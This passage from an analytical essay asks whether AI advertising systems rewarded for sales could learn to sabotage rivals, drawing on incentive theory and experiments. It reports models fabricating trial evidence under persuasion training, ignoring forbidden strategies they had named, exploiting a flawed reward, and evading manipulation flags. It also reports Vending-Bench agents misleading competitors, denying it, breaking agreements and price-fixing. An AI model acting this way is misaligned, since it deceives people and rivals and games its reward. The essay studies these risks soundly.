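Some effects on models also seem to be the opposite of those on people. The sombre video barely changed people's ratings of Nissan, whereas a dry insurance digest changed the models' decisions about greeting cards. Pairing a brand with something unpleasant usually makes people like it less, but criticism of a product's packaging made models more likely to choose it. Sellers have long used scarcity to hurry human shoppers, but in the price experiments "Only a few left in stock" was worth just 1.6% to GPT-4o, and at equal prices Claude Sonnet chose the product with that sentence only 19% of the time. However, Buecheler and colleagues tested only one wording and relied on earlier research for the comparison with people.

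The usual explanation of the human adjacency effect is that people assume B chose or tolerated its surroundings. This explanation remains untested on models. None of these studies put a hateful post beside a seller's page to see whether the model would trust the seller less.

Association effects would also have to work differently on a model that starts each conversation afresh, because it can't hold a dislike of B for weeks as a shopper can. A's food poisoning stories would have to be among the pages the model reads, or in the text that developers use to train later models. Their presence in training text might matter when products are otherwise alike, since Chu and Hou found that models then always chose the brand they knew from training. But any such effect could be easy to override, since a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star was enough for an unknown brand to win half the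 time.

Some models penalise sellers who push too hard. With Claude Sonnet, an invented skincare brand beat the well-known one 55% of the time when claims of expert backing were moderate, but only 9% of the time when they were aggressive. With GPT-4o mini, the same change raised the figure from 69% to 93%.

Bagga and colleagues came closer to testing backlash. They told five models to flag questionable product descriptions and rank them lower, then tried 14 kinds of manipulative rewriting, two of which disparaged rivals. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, and the rewrites that drew more flags tended to do worse in the rankings. The effect resembles backlash, but the models had instructions to penalise manipulation, whereas voters turned against attacking candidates without being told to.

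The researchers also had an optimizer revise four of the rewriting instructions so that the rewritten listings would rank well without being flagged. The average flag rate fell by 60 percentage points, and the listings ranked about two places higher than the original rewrites. The instructions that began as manipulative shifted towards neutral, factual prose. This suggests that a penalty for flags can steer an optimizer away from visible manipulation, at least when it can change only its own listing.

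*SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a filter that checks for disparagement more directly. A second model receives the names of the competing products and scores text added to a listing for manipulation. A line calling a competitor overrated is given as an example of high manipulation.

These penalties fall on the listing that contains the offending text. A may drop in the ranking if it disparages B on its own page, but the model has no obvious reason to mark A down for the same words on a forum. This gives A much the same incentive to hide its role as human backlash does. Hiding wouldn't remove the risk found in the shopping test, because even an anonymous complaint about B's packaging would put B's name in front of the model and could make it more likely to recommend B's kettle.

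## When a reward makes sabotage worthwhile, and when a system can learn it

Whether shoppers choose a kettle themselves or ask an AI assistant, A's system has an incentive to sabotage B's message only if the sabotage raises its reward. A simple model of competition gives an idea of how much it could. Let *u* be the appeal of A's kettle and *v* the combined appeal of all its rivals, where a kettle with twice the appeal sells twice as many. A's share of sales is then

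$$\frac{u}{u+v}$$

A can increase this share by raising *u* or lowering *v*. A reward for A's own sales therefore also rewards harm to rivals, even if nobody at A has mentioned them.

Suppose B is A's only rival and the two kettles are equally appealing. If sabotage reduces B's appeal by 4%, A's share rises from 50% to 51.0%. Making A's kettle 4% more appealing would have almost the same effect. With ten equal rivals, A starts with 9.1% of sales, and a 4% fall in one rival's appeal adds only 0.03 percentage points. Making A's kettle 4% more appealing would add 0.33 points, ten times as much.

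Reducing B's appeal by a small percentage gains A a fraction of what A would gain by raising its own appeal by the same percentage. That fraction is B's share of the sales that A doesn't have, so B's size matters more than the number of competitors. If A has 5% of the market and B has 80%, the fraction is 0.84, however many small companies share the rest.

In the model, the shoppers B loses spread out among the other sellers in proportion to their existing shares. If A and B sell nearly identical kettles, A will probably get more than its proportional share. A could also get less, as Lamberti did in Cava de' Tirreni, where the idle candidate gained from his attacks. The model also leaves out backlash, which would reduce A's gain.

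### Clicks, sales, market share and margin

A reward for clicks on A's own adverts gives the system little reason to harm B. Someone scrolling through a feed can click on both adverts, so putting them off B's doesn't send them to A's. The incentive is stronger on a page where people usually click on one thing and leave, such as a list of search results.

When a reward is based on sales, it matters a lot which measure of sales is used. Suppose A and B are the only kettle sellers, each sells 500 a week, and B then loses 100 customers because of sabotage. In one case, 20 of those customers buy A's kettle and the rest keep their old ones. In the other, the food poisoning stories make people uneasy about kettles in general, so nobody switches to A and A loses 10 customers too.

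| Reward | 20 of B's customers switch to A | Nobody switches and A loses 10 customers |
|---|---|---|
| A's sales | +20 | −10 |
| A's market share | +6.5 points | +5.1 points |
| A's sales minus B's sales | +120 | +90 |

In the second case, the sabotage reduces A's own kettle sales, so a reward for A's sales would discourage it, but a reward for market share or for A's margin over B would encourage it.

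A margin reward also removes most of the protection that comes from having many competitors. With ten equal rivals, the 4% fall in B's appeal adds 0.03 points to A's share but 0.36 points to A's lead over B, because the lead includes all of B's loss. A's managers might still choose a margin reward for innocent reasons, since comparing A with a rival cancels out changes that affect everyone, such as a cold winter that increases tea drinking. But A would need B's sales figures, which companies seldom publish weekly.

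### Tracing the reward through B's loss

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find incentives like these from a diagram, without any numbers. The diagram contains the system's decision, its reward and the things in between, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If the reward is A's sales, two chains of arrows matter here:

```
A's actions → A's advert → shoppers' response to A → A's sales
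A's actions → what surrounds B's advert → shoppers' response to B → A's sales
```

They define an instrumental control incentive as follows. Let *U* be the reward when the system follows its best policy. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward if *X* took the value that some action *d* would give it, while everything else stayed as it was. The system has an instrumental control incentive over *X* if, for every optimal policy, some *d* gives

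$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

In other words, changing *X* alone would change the expected reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the reward. Shoppers' response to B is on such a chain, but the weather isn't, because A's system can't control it, even though it would benefit from doing so.

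The arrows in the causal diagram depend on the reward. If the reward is clicks in a feed where people can click on both adverts, the response to B doesn't affect the reward, so no arrow links them. A's system might still harm B by pushing B's advert down the feed, but only as a side effect. A margin reward adds a path from the response to B, through B's sales, to the reward.

The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The market with one rival and the market with ten have the same two chains, but the gain from harming B is about 31 times smaller with ten rivals.

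### Removing the payment for harm

Changing what a reward measures can remove an unwanted incentive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and could get more clicks by making users more emotional, and so easier to predict. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward.

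*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this into a general method. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. The system then earns reward only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the designer calculates the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour.

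Their simplest example is a robot fetching an ice cream. A long path earns it 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it, and an ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes them into the river. The path-specific robot calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

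For A's system, the delicate part could be shoppers' response to B's advert. Suppose B is the only rival, a better photograph makes A's kettle 4% more appealing, and sabotage makes B's 4% less appealing. A's share then rises from 50% to 52%. A path-specific objective would treat B's appeal as unchanged and credit the system with a share of 51.0%. The system would therefore learn to use better photographs but gain nothing from the sabotage.

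The calculation requires an estimate of how shoppers would otherwise have responded to B. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the effects of a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or holding it fixed. For A, this would mean simulating a month in which its system only ran A's adverts, projecting B's recent trend, or using last week's figure.

In a simulated recommendation system where users grew more interested in whatever they saw, all three approaches reduced the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. Each added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change something doesn't stop a system from changing it by accident, so A's evening adverts could still push B's down into the crime stories.

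The designer also needs a correct causal diagram and some way to observe the delicate part, which is difficult when that part is shoppers' opinions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. A would need a simulated market or further assumptions to work out how much weeks of food poisoning posts had contributed to its sales.

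Someone must also decide which effects shouldn't count. If shoppers' entire response to B is classed as delicate, the system gets no credit for an honest advert that makes B's kettle look expensive. A also has to accept lower sales whenever sabotage would have worked, just as the robot earned 1 point instead of 10, and A's managers may not agree to that.

### From an incentive to a habit

A's system can learn sabotage by trial and error only if it can affect what surrounds B's advert. Its control is imprecise because it can promote the kitchen fire story, but the platform decides whether a particular shopper sees the story directly above B's advert.

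The system also has to try the tactic at least occasionally, since training can't reinforce an action that never occurs. Some systems try new actions at random, while others choose only from a list that people have approved.

Delay makes some tactics much harder to learn than others. If the kitchen fire works, it works within minutes. The food poisoning posts might affect a purchase several weeks later, when some of the dislike may have faded. If A's system counts only the sales made within a week of a post, it will record the cost of the posts and miss most of the benefit.

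The system then has to work out which of its actions earned the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose it promotes the fire story in the same week that it changes A's photograph and cuts the price. If sales rise, it can't identify which action was responsible unless it varied them independently. Advertising systems already struggle with a simpler version of this problem. Rijo mentions a test in which Advantage+ apparently caused only 17% of the sales and other responses that Meta's measurements credited to it.

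Poor credit assignment could also teach the system to sabotage B even when this doesn't help A. Kitchen fires might be in the news more often in winter, when people also buy more kettles. A system that learned from past sales without a randomised comparison could wrongly attribute A's extra winter sales to the fire stories and keep promoting them. The stories could still harm B.

### How many shoppers the system would need to observe

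A rule of thumb for comparing two groups shows how hard the benefits of sabotage would be to detect:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of exposures needed in each group, *p* is the usual response rate and *δ* is the difference to detect. With this many exposures, a standard test would detect a real difference of *δ* about 80% of the time. Suppose that 2% of exposures to A's advert lead to a sale, and that this rate rises in proportion to A's market share. For the last column, suppose also that A gets 100,000 exposures a day and divides them equally between the groups.

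| Change | A's response rate | Exposures per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better copy raises A's sales by 5% | 2% to 2.100% | 314,000 | 6 days |
| A's only rival loses 4% of its appeal | 2% to 2.041% | 1.9 million | 38 days |
| One of ten equal rivals loses 4% of its appeal | 2% to 2.007% | 59 million | More than 3 years |

These figures probably understate how many exposures a system would need to learn sabotage, because halving an effect quadruples the exposures needed to detect it. If A's only rival lost 1% of its appeal instead of 4%, the system would need about 31 million exposures per group. If the 4% loss occurred only among the one in ten shoppers who saw the story and B's advert together, it would need about 190 million.

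Real advertising data are often noisier still, because some customers spend far more than others. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) describes a typical online campaign by a large American retailer. To earn a 25% return on its advertising, the retailer had to increase sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss a 35-cent increase about three times in four. By the rule of thumb, the experiment would need roughly 735,000 people per group.

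Lewis and Rao analysed 25 advertising experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. According to a World Bank blog post, only 10 could reliably detect whether the advertising had any effect on customers, and only 3 could distinguish a return of zero from one of 50%. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the typical confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. These companies were trying to measure the effect of their own adverts, whereas A's system would have to detect the smaller effect of what it did to someone else's adverts.

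RL can make an action more likely without a statistically significant result, so A's system could drift towards sabotage on weaker evidence. But if the effect is tiny, chance would push the system away from sabotage nearly as often as towards it. The system would also be learning other improvements, some of which are easier to detect. At a 2% response rate, it would need only about 3,900 exposures per group to detect a 45% gain from better wording.

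A platform could learn from far more data than a single seller could. A system trained on thousands of advertisers' campaigns might collect 59 million exposures in a short time, if the tactic worked similarly for kettles, shoes and insurance. The need for such large samples therefore protects B better against A's own system than against one that pools everyone's results.

Designers also face a trade-off when choosing a reward. Clicks are frequent and arrive quickly, so a system can learn from them easily, but they usually give it little incentive to harm competitors. Sales give it a stronger incentive but are rarer and slower. Jiang and colleagues chose clicks for AdLlama because purchases were too sparse and noisy, which happens to make sabotage less rewarding. *RELATE* (2026), by contrast, describes an RL-trained advert writer whose reward includes the rate at which people buy or take some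 other desired action.

### Reasoning from what a model already knows

A language model might suggest sabotage without learning it by trial and error, because its training text probably includes a good deal about brand safety, negative campaigning and dirty tricks in business. If A asked a model to increase kettle sales and gave it tools for posting and commenting, the model could suggest putting something unpleasant near B's advert before it had any sales data.

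A system that Meta has used for marketing emails and notifications separates writing messages from testing them. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave human-written messages to a language model that they had not trained for this task and asked it for versions that would perform better. A smaller model, trained on past experiments, ranked the suggestions, and the language model used the ranking to write another batch. People reviewed the best candidates, and a live experiment then sent more traffic to the versions that seemed to be working.

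The main experiment tested 40 AI-refined emails and 10 human-written ones on 5.1 million recipients. The best AI-refined email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one. But the email the ranking model put first finished 43rd out of 50, and the eventual winner had been ranked only 19th. The language model could produce strong candidates without millions of readers, but only the live test showed which ones they were.

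Sabotage could follow the same pattern. Training can't reinforce a tactic the system never tries, but a model's existing knowledge would make sabotage one of the options. Lee and colleagues note that their live experiment can't find a winner that wasn't among the candidates. But they asked their model only for better wording, so their results don't show that it would suggest harming a competitor.

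A model able to reason about why sabotage might work could also choose a more sensitive test. Instead of waiting for A's sales to change, it could run a survey that showed people B's advert in different surroundings and measured how much they liked the kettle. By the same rule of thumb, the survey would need only about 400 people per group to detect an effect size (d) of 0.2. Lower ratings in some surroundings would establish harm to B under the survey's conditions, but the model would still need the much larger samples to confirm that A sold more kettles as a result.

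It might need that confirmation, because plausible ideas about persuasion can be wrong. For example, a model that had read the research on human shoppers might post complaints about B's packaging to influence AI assistants. But in the shopping experiments by Zheng and colleagues, irrelevant criticism of the wrong product made models more likely to choose it, so the complaints could help B.

But a model can also act on an idea without testing it. If A's system predicts with high confidence that the food poisoning posts will help, it may publish them without ever measuring whether they did. The large sample sizes that testing requires would then not protect B.

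### Meta's advert writer and newer systems

AdLlama, Meta's RL-trained advert writer, lacks most of the conditions for learning indirect sabotage. It only suggests alternatives to the main text an advertiser has drafted, and the advertiser can select, edit or ignore them. It can't post comments, choose what appears near a competitor or publish anything without the advertiser's approval.

Its reward didn't depend on B's loss either, because the reward model scored only the advert's text. The model learned from about seven million pairs of adverts, each with at least 2,000 views, yet it picked the better of two new texts only about 57% of the time. Rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones resembles the redesign Everitt and colleagues proposed for recommendations, although Meta's aim was to improve click rates.

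AdLlama also couldn't experiment on real users during training, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a single round of learning from past data. They suggest that later versions could learn repeatedly from the results of their own adverts, which might help them discover new kinds of text. Even then, AdLlama wouldn't control placement, so it couldn't learn to put a fire story above B's advert. It could learn to mention unpleasant things about competitors in A's adverts if that attracted clicks, but readers would be able to see those mentions.

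AdLlama's training showed that even a system with very limited powers can exploit a flawed reward. After enough training, its scores kept rising while its writing became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by monitoring AdLlama with a second scoring model, asking people to judge samples, and choosing a version from before the decline.

Other recent systems also work mainly on text. Lee and colleagues tested an email system that uses live experiments, but it chooses wording and can't control what appears around a rival's message. *Interactor* (2026) describes a model trained with RL to write advert descriptions, which has been running in a large search advertising system since late May 2026. The model's training rewards include consistency with the advert's landing page.

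Advantage+ controls placement only by choosing among Meta's services, such as Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads. Meta's wider ranking software helps decide which adverts people see, so Meta has more influence over neighbouring adverts than A does. But B is also Meta's customer, and Meta has no obvious reason to weaken B's advertising for A's benefit.

Advertisers are handing more of their work to AI. Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, reports that advertisers will need to supply only context and guidance. Rijo reports that in April 2026 Meta released tools that let outside AI agents create campaigns directly. Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026) describes further agents for creating and improving campaigns, and more connections to outside AI tools.

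These tools alone don't give an agent control over what surrounds B's advert. But A could connect the same agent to its own social media accounts and tell it to maximise sales. The agent would then have an incentive to harm B, some control over what surrounds B's advert, regular feedback, and a language model's knowledge of how people react to such surroundings. It still couldn't reliably place a fire story directly above the advert, but it could comment underneath.

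## What persuasion-trained and competing AI systems have done

Researchers have trained language models to persuade, and have let AI agents compete with one another for profit. In the training experiments, each model controlled only its own words, so none could have learned to place content about a kitchen fire above a rival's advert. Most learned to make more false claims. The agents competing for profit did harm one another, sometimes indirectly, but the researchers did not train them on the results.

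### A prosecutor rewarded for the juror's belief

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a game based on 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model plays the prosecutor. It receives the charge and a list of the evidence, and argues for conviction over three rounds. A second model plays the juror, who replies after each round and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The prosecutor's instructions include a request to be honest, but the reward ignores honesty:

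$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

Here *μ*₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, *μ*₃ is the probability after the third round, and *r*<sub>f</sub> is a score for following the required format. A prosecutor who moves a stubborn juror from 0.10 to 0.96 earns 0.86 for persuasion, whether or not the arguments are true.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors, using 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Against the stubborn juror, the average rise in belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a maximum of 0.90. Over the same training, fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed,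 because the latest trial in the collection took place in 1913.

Fabrication was more frequent when the juror was harder to convince. After training, the smaller model invented evidence in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. Fabrication also spread to two games the models had not trained on, in which they tried to interest a buyer in a house or gave nutrition advice. The larger model's fabricated claims more than doubled in those games.

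Part of this growth probably comes from the game's rules. The juror is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true, so a juror who follows this instruction has no reason to question the surveillance video, and there is no defence lawyer to object. Fabrication would presumably work less well against someone who could check the record, as a shopper can check some claims about a kettle.

The same model acted as the juror and as the auditor that counted the fabrications. To check its audits, Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review its verdicts on 30 games, and they agreed with 95% of them. (The students saw the verdicts first, which may have made agreement more likely.)

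### Which strategies earned the reward

Wei and colleagues listed 42 persuasion strategies to find out which ones the reward favoured. They classed 31 as acceptable, including logical appeals and storytelling, and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies include false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, threats, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to believe, for example that the probability of guilt is now over 90%.

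They then analysed 8,800 games that the two models had played under various instructions. A simple comparison of games with and without a strategy would be misleading, because some cases have stronger evidence and some instructions produce better arguments. They therefore removed the average effects of the case and of the model and its instructions before calculating a correlation for each strategy *k*:

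$$r_k = \mathrm{Corr}(\tilde{x}_k, \tilde{y})$$

In this formula, *x*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the prosecutor used the strategy and 0 if not, *y* is the juror's final belief, and the tildes mark the adjusted values. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the highest correlations, and training had increased these three strategies the most. But logical appeals and anchoring (offering an early piece of information as a reference point) also had high correlations.

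So the reward failed to separate honesty from dishonesty, rather than consistently favouring dishonesty, and the models learned whatever worked and was easy to find, as one would expect from the Price equation. The correlations don't prove that the false claims themselves persuaded the juror, because arguments with more fabrication might also have been more forceful in other ways.

None of the 42 strategies involves interfering with a rival's message, because the prosecutor had no opponent. The model received the evidence and the juror's replies, and it could change only its own argument. The classification would also fit A's system poorly. It lists "priming", the use of small cues such as words or images to influence people's thoughts, as an acceptable strategy, and the kitchen fire could fairly be described as priming.

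### False claims the model no longer recognised

A fabricated claim may be a lie, or the model may have mistaken it for real evidence. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked each version of the model whether the claims were true.

Fabrications from later in training were easier for any given version of the model to reject, but later versions accepted more false claims as true. All versions made more mistakes when the question came mid-trial, while the model was still acting as prosecutor. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably error rather than deliberate deception.

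The researchers next trained the models to persuade and to recognise fabricated claims at the same time. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used misaligned strategies about as often as before. If this carries over to other tactics, A's system might answer correctly that the fire story is bad for B and still promote the story.

### Instructions faded and penalties cost persuasion

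Telling the models which strategies were forbidden had a small effect that did not last. Before RL, giving them definitions of all 42 strategies reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 614 arguments in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. When these arguments came from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%.

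Both kinds of guidance became less effective once training for belief change began, though the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better. In some games, the model identified the prohibited strategies in its written reasoning but still used them in its argument.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy the auditor found, so three kinds would cancel the largest possible gain from a stubborn juror. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one. When the models started from GPT-5.4-mini's clean arguments, the number fell by 72.1% and 60.5%.

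This came with a smaller gain in persuasiveness. With the penalty alone, the rise in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one. Without a penalty, and with simpler instructions, it had grown by about 76% and 132%. Adding the clean arguments recovered some of the lost gain, mainly for the larger model, where the increase reached 48.5%.

The use of coercive strategies fell more than the use of distortive ones, such as false information. This may be partly because the penalty applied only once per game to each kind of strategy, so inventing a second witness added no further penalty. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

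A penalty like this also covers only the behaviour on its list. If the prosecutor had been able to choose what the juror read just before a defence lawyer's speech, the 11 forbidden strategies wouldn't have covered that choice. It's an open question whether training would then have shifted the model towards this tactic, but the model would still have had one useful tactic that carried no penalty.

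### Competing for the same votes and likes

The prosecutor had no rival for the juror's attention. El and Zou's work is closer to the example of the two kettle sellers because they made messages compete. They trained models to write sales pitches, campaign speeches based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. In all three tasks, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

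For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini simulated these people from short biographies, some of which described fictional characters. One method trained the model only on the message that most of them preferred. The other also trained it to predict their comments on both messages.

The table shows each trained model's gain against its untrained version, in percentage points above an even split. It also shows the share of messages that a checking model flagged as disinformation before and after training.

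| Model and training method | Gain in votes | Campaign disinformation | Gain in likes | Social media disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred messages | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, preferred messages and comments | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, preferred messages | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Llama, preferred messages and comments | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

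The headline 188.6% rise in social media disinformation comes from the second row, where the share rose by about three percentage points. Llama, the exception, gained likes while its disinformation fell by 14.7% with one method and 28.9% with the other, so competition for an audience doesn't always reward falsehood. Even after those changes, Llama's posts contained more disinformation than Qwen's.

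"Disinformation" here means only numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source, because that was all the checking model looked for. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, where the article had "at least 78". A post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing would have passed if its numbers matched the article.

The increases also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist language in speeches still rose for both models and both methods. But campaign disinformation did not change on average, and Llama's social media disinformation fell again.

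El and Zou also checked one result with real people. They asked 38 participants to compare sales descriptions from Llama before and after training, and the trained version won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. Simulated shoppers had chosen it at nearly the same rate. The gain is probably real, but it looks more certain than it is because the analysis treated the 925 choices as independent, even though each person made many of them. The check also didn't test whether people were choosing the dishonest descriptions.

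A model in these experiments saw the source material when it wrote, but not the competing message, and it could change only its own text. Since a shopper who rejected one message had to choose the other, harming the competing message would have helped a model as much as improving its own, but the models had no way to do so. They couldn't even sensibly disparage a rival product during training, because both messages described the same product.

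El and Zou ran into a safeguard when they tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service, which rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### What else the trained persuaders learned

Training a model to persuade doesn't have to produce obvious misconduct. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small Llama model to move another model's opinion of a claim along a seven-point scale. The trained model could change only its own arguments, and it had no competitor.

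In three-round conversations, training raised the small model's average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points, far below the 1.27 points for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training. The improvement carried over to audiences the small model had not been trained on. Its shift rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against a Mistral model, and from 0.80 to 0.87 against a Qwen model. A tactic that A's system learned on one AI reader might therefore work on others.

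When Cheng and You had a model classify the arguments, the most common strategies were evidence, credibility and impact. An argument can be classified as "evidence" whether or not its evidence exists, and the prosecutor's surveillance video would probably have been classified that way too. This result is therefore compatible with the courtroom one, even though it looks more reassuring.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a training method that estimates the listener's beliefs during the conversation and rewards the model for progress along the way. The paper reports that models trained this way learned to find out what the listener thought before trying to change it, and that they did substantially better than models rewarded only for the final outcome.

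Feedback of this kind could ease the problem of slow and noisy sales data for A's system, because a simulated shopper could report an opinion of B after every post. But the system would then learn what harms B in the eyes of a simulated shopper, who may be easier to sway than a real one. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Bozdag and colleagues whose title summarizes its finding on this point: *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*.

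### Rival vending machines

The persuasion experiments gave models a reward but no way to reach a rival. Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a version in which agents can interact with rivals. In the standard test, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, handling stock, prices and negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can make deals and trade goods with one another.

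These agents pursued a profit goal during the test, but their profits were not used to train them. Their behaviour therefore shows what an already trained model will do when it has a goal, competitors and a way to affect them, but it can't show what training on profit would teach.

The closest case to indirect sabotage involved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Futurism, it deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied doing so several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors desperate for stock. A competitor who pays too much for cola has to charge more or earn less, and if it charges more, customers see the higher price but not the reason for it. In the kettle example, A would be recommending an overpriced factory to B.

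Unlike the kitchen fire, this tactic worked by misleading the competitor, not by changing what customers saw around the competitor's machine. Trying to change how customers felt about a seller would have had little effect, because Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest options, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5 planning to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also started price-fixing in one Arena round, which neither of its competitors (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) did. Price-fixing is a different kind of misconduct from sabotage, because it harms customers and may benefit the other sellers.

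An agent can use an agreement against its rivals by breaking it. In a round from July 2026, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). With customers who choose the cheapest drink, a one-cent difference would be enough to take most sales from any agent that kept the agreement.

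Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in that round, Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke one, according to Andon Labs' count as reported by TechFeed. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices. It also offered bulk discounts to competitors who would follow its retail prices, though nobody had told it to sell wholesale.

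### Whether misconduct paid

Sol won the July round, Opus 5 came second and Kimi K3 came last. Opus 5 had broken the most agreements and Kimi K3 had the cleanest record. Sol had broken far fewer agreements than Opus 5, but it had also undercut its own truce. Three models in one round can't show whether breaking agreements helps a model win. The counts also don't account for how many agreements each model made, so a model may have broken few because it made few.

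Comparisons between generations of Claude are also unclear. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 set a record in the single-seller test, with an average balance of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for Gemini 3, the previous best. The later Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less.

Opus 4.8's reported mistakes suggest that its lost profits had causes other than good behaviour. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept the price of a Coke well above its competitors' even when sales stopped. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Lying can help in a negotiation, so honesty might explain some of the difference in supplier prices, but an honest agent could have avoided the other mistakes.

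The agents may have recognised the simulation and treated ruthless tactics as part of a game. In response to this objection, Petersson of Andon Labs told TechFeed that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. Anthropic's tests, published days before the July results, found less deceptive behaviour in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. Those tests and the July results could both be right, since a standard audit and a year of competition put different pressures on a model.

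### Influence through a shared forum

A newer design gives an agent some control over what another agent reads. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), two agents do research and post their findings on a shared forum. In one condition, the researchers secretly instruct one agent to make the other abandon its line of research. The instructed agent can influence the other only through its posts and how it presents its own results. It must not invent facts, and its posts have to look like ordinary research to anyone who checks them later.

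Like A, the agent has to use true statements that each look innocent on their own. But the people running the experiment chose its goal and told it to hide that goal. The agent is also trying to redirect a reader, while A would be trying to weaken B's message in the eyes of a third party. The experiment can show how well agents do this when asked, but it isn't designed to test whether a reward for sales would lead them to do it.

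### The missing experiment

An experiment to test whether A's system would learn sabotage needs a reward that can depend on a rival and a system that can change the rival's surroundings. It could start with a feed containing adverts for two fictional kettle brands, ordinary posts, and an advert for a bookshop, which competes with neither brand.

A's system would write its own advert, then choose a few posts from a large pool and decide where to place them. Beforehand, people would separately rate how upsetting and how offensive each post in the pool is, because sad news from a respectable source seems to do adverts little harm. B's system would also write adverts, but the researchers would keep it fixed at first so that any change in B's results came from A. Later runs could let both systems learn.

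The researchers would train separate copies of A's system on different rewards:

| Reward for A's system | Does harm to B raise it? |
|---|---|
| Clicks on A's advert, when shoppers can click on both | Hardly |
| A's sales, when each shopper buys one kettle | Yes |
| A's sales, when shoppers who turn away from B buy nothing | No |
| A's sales minus B's sales | Yes, even if nobody switches to A |

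The second and third rewards are the most useful to compare. Both count A's sales, so both train the system to write good adverts, and they differ only in whether A gains when B loses.

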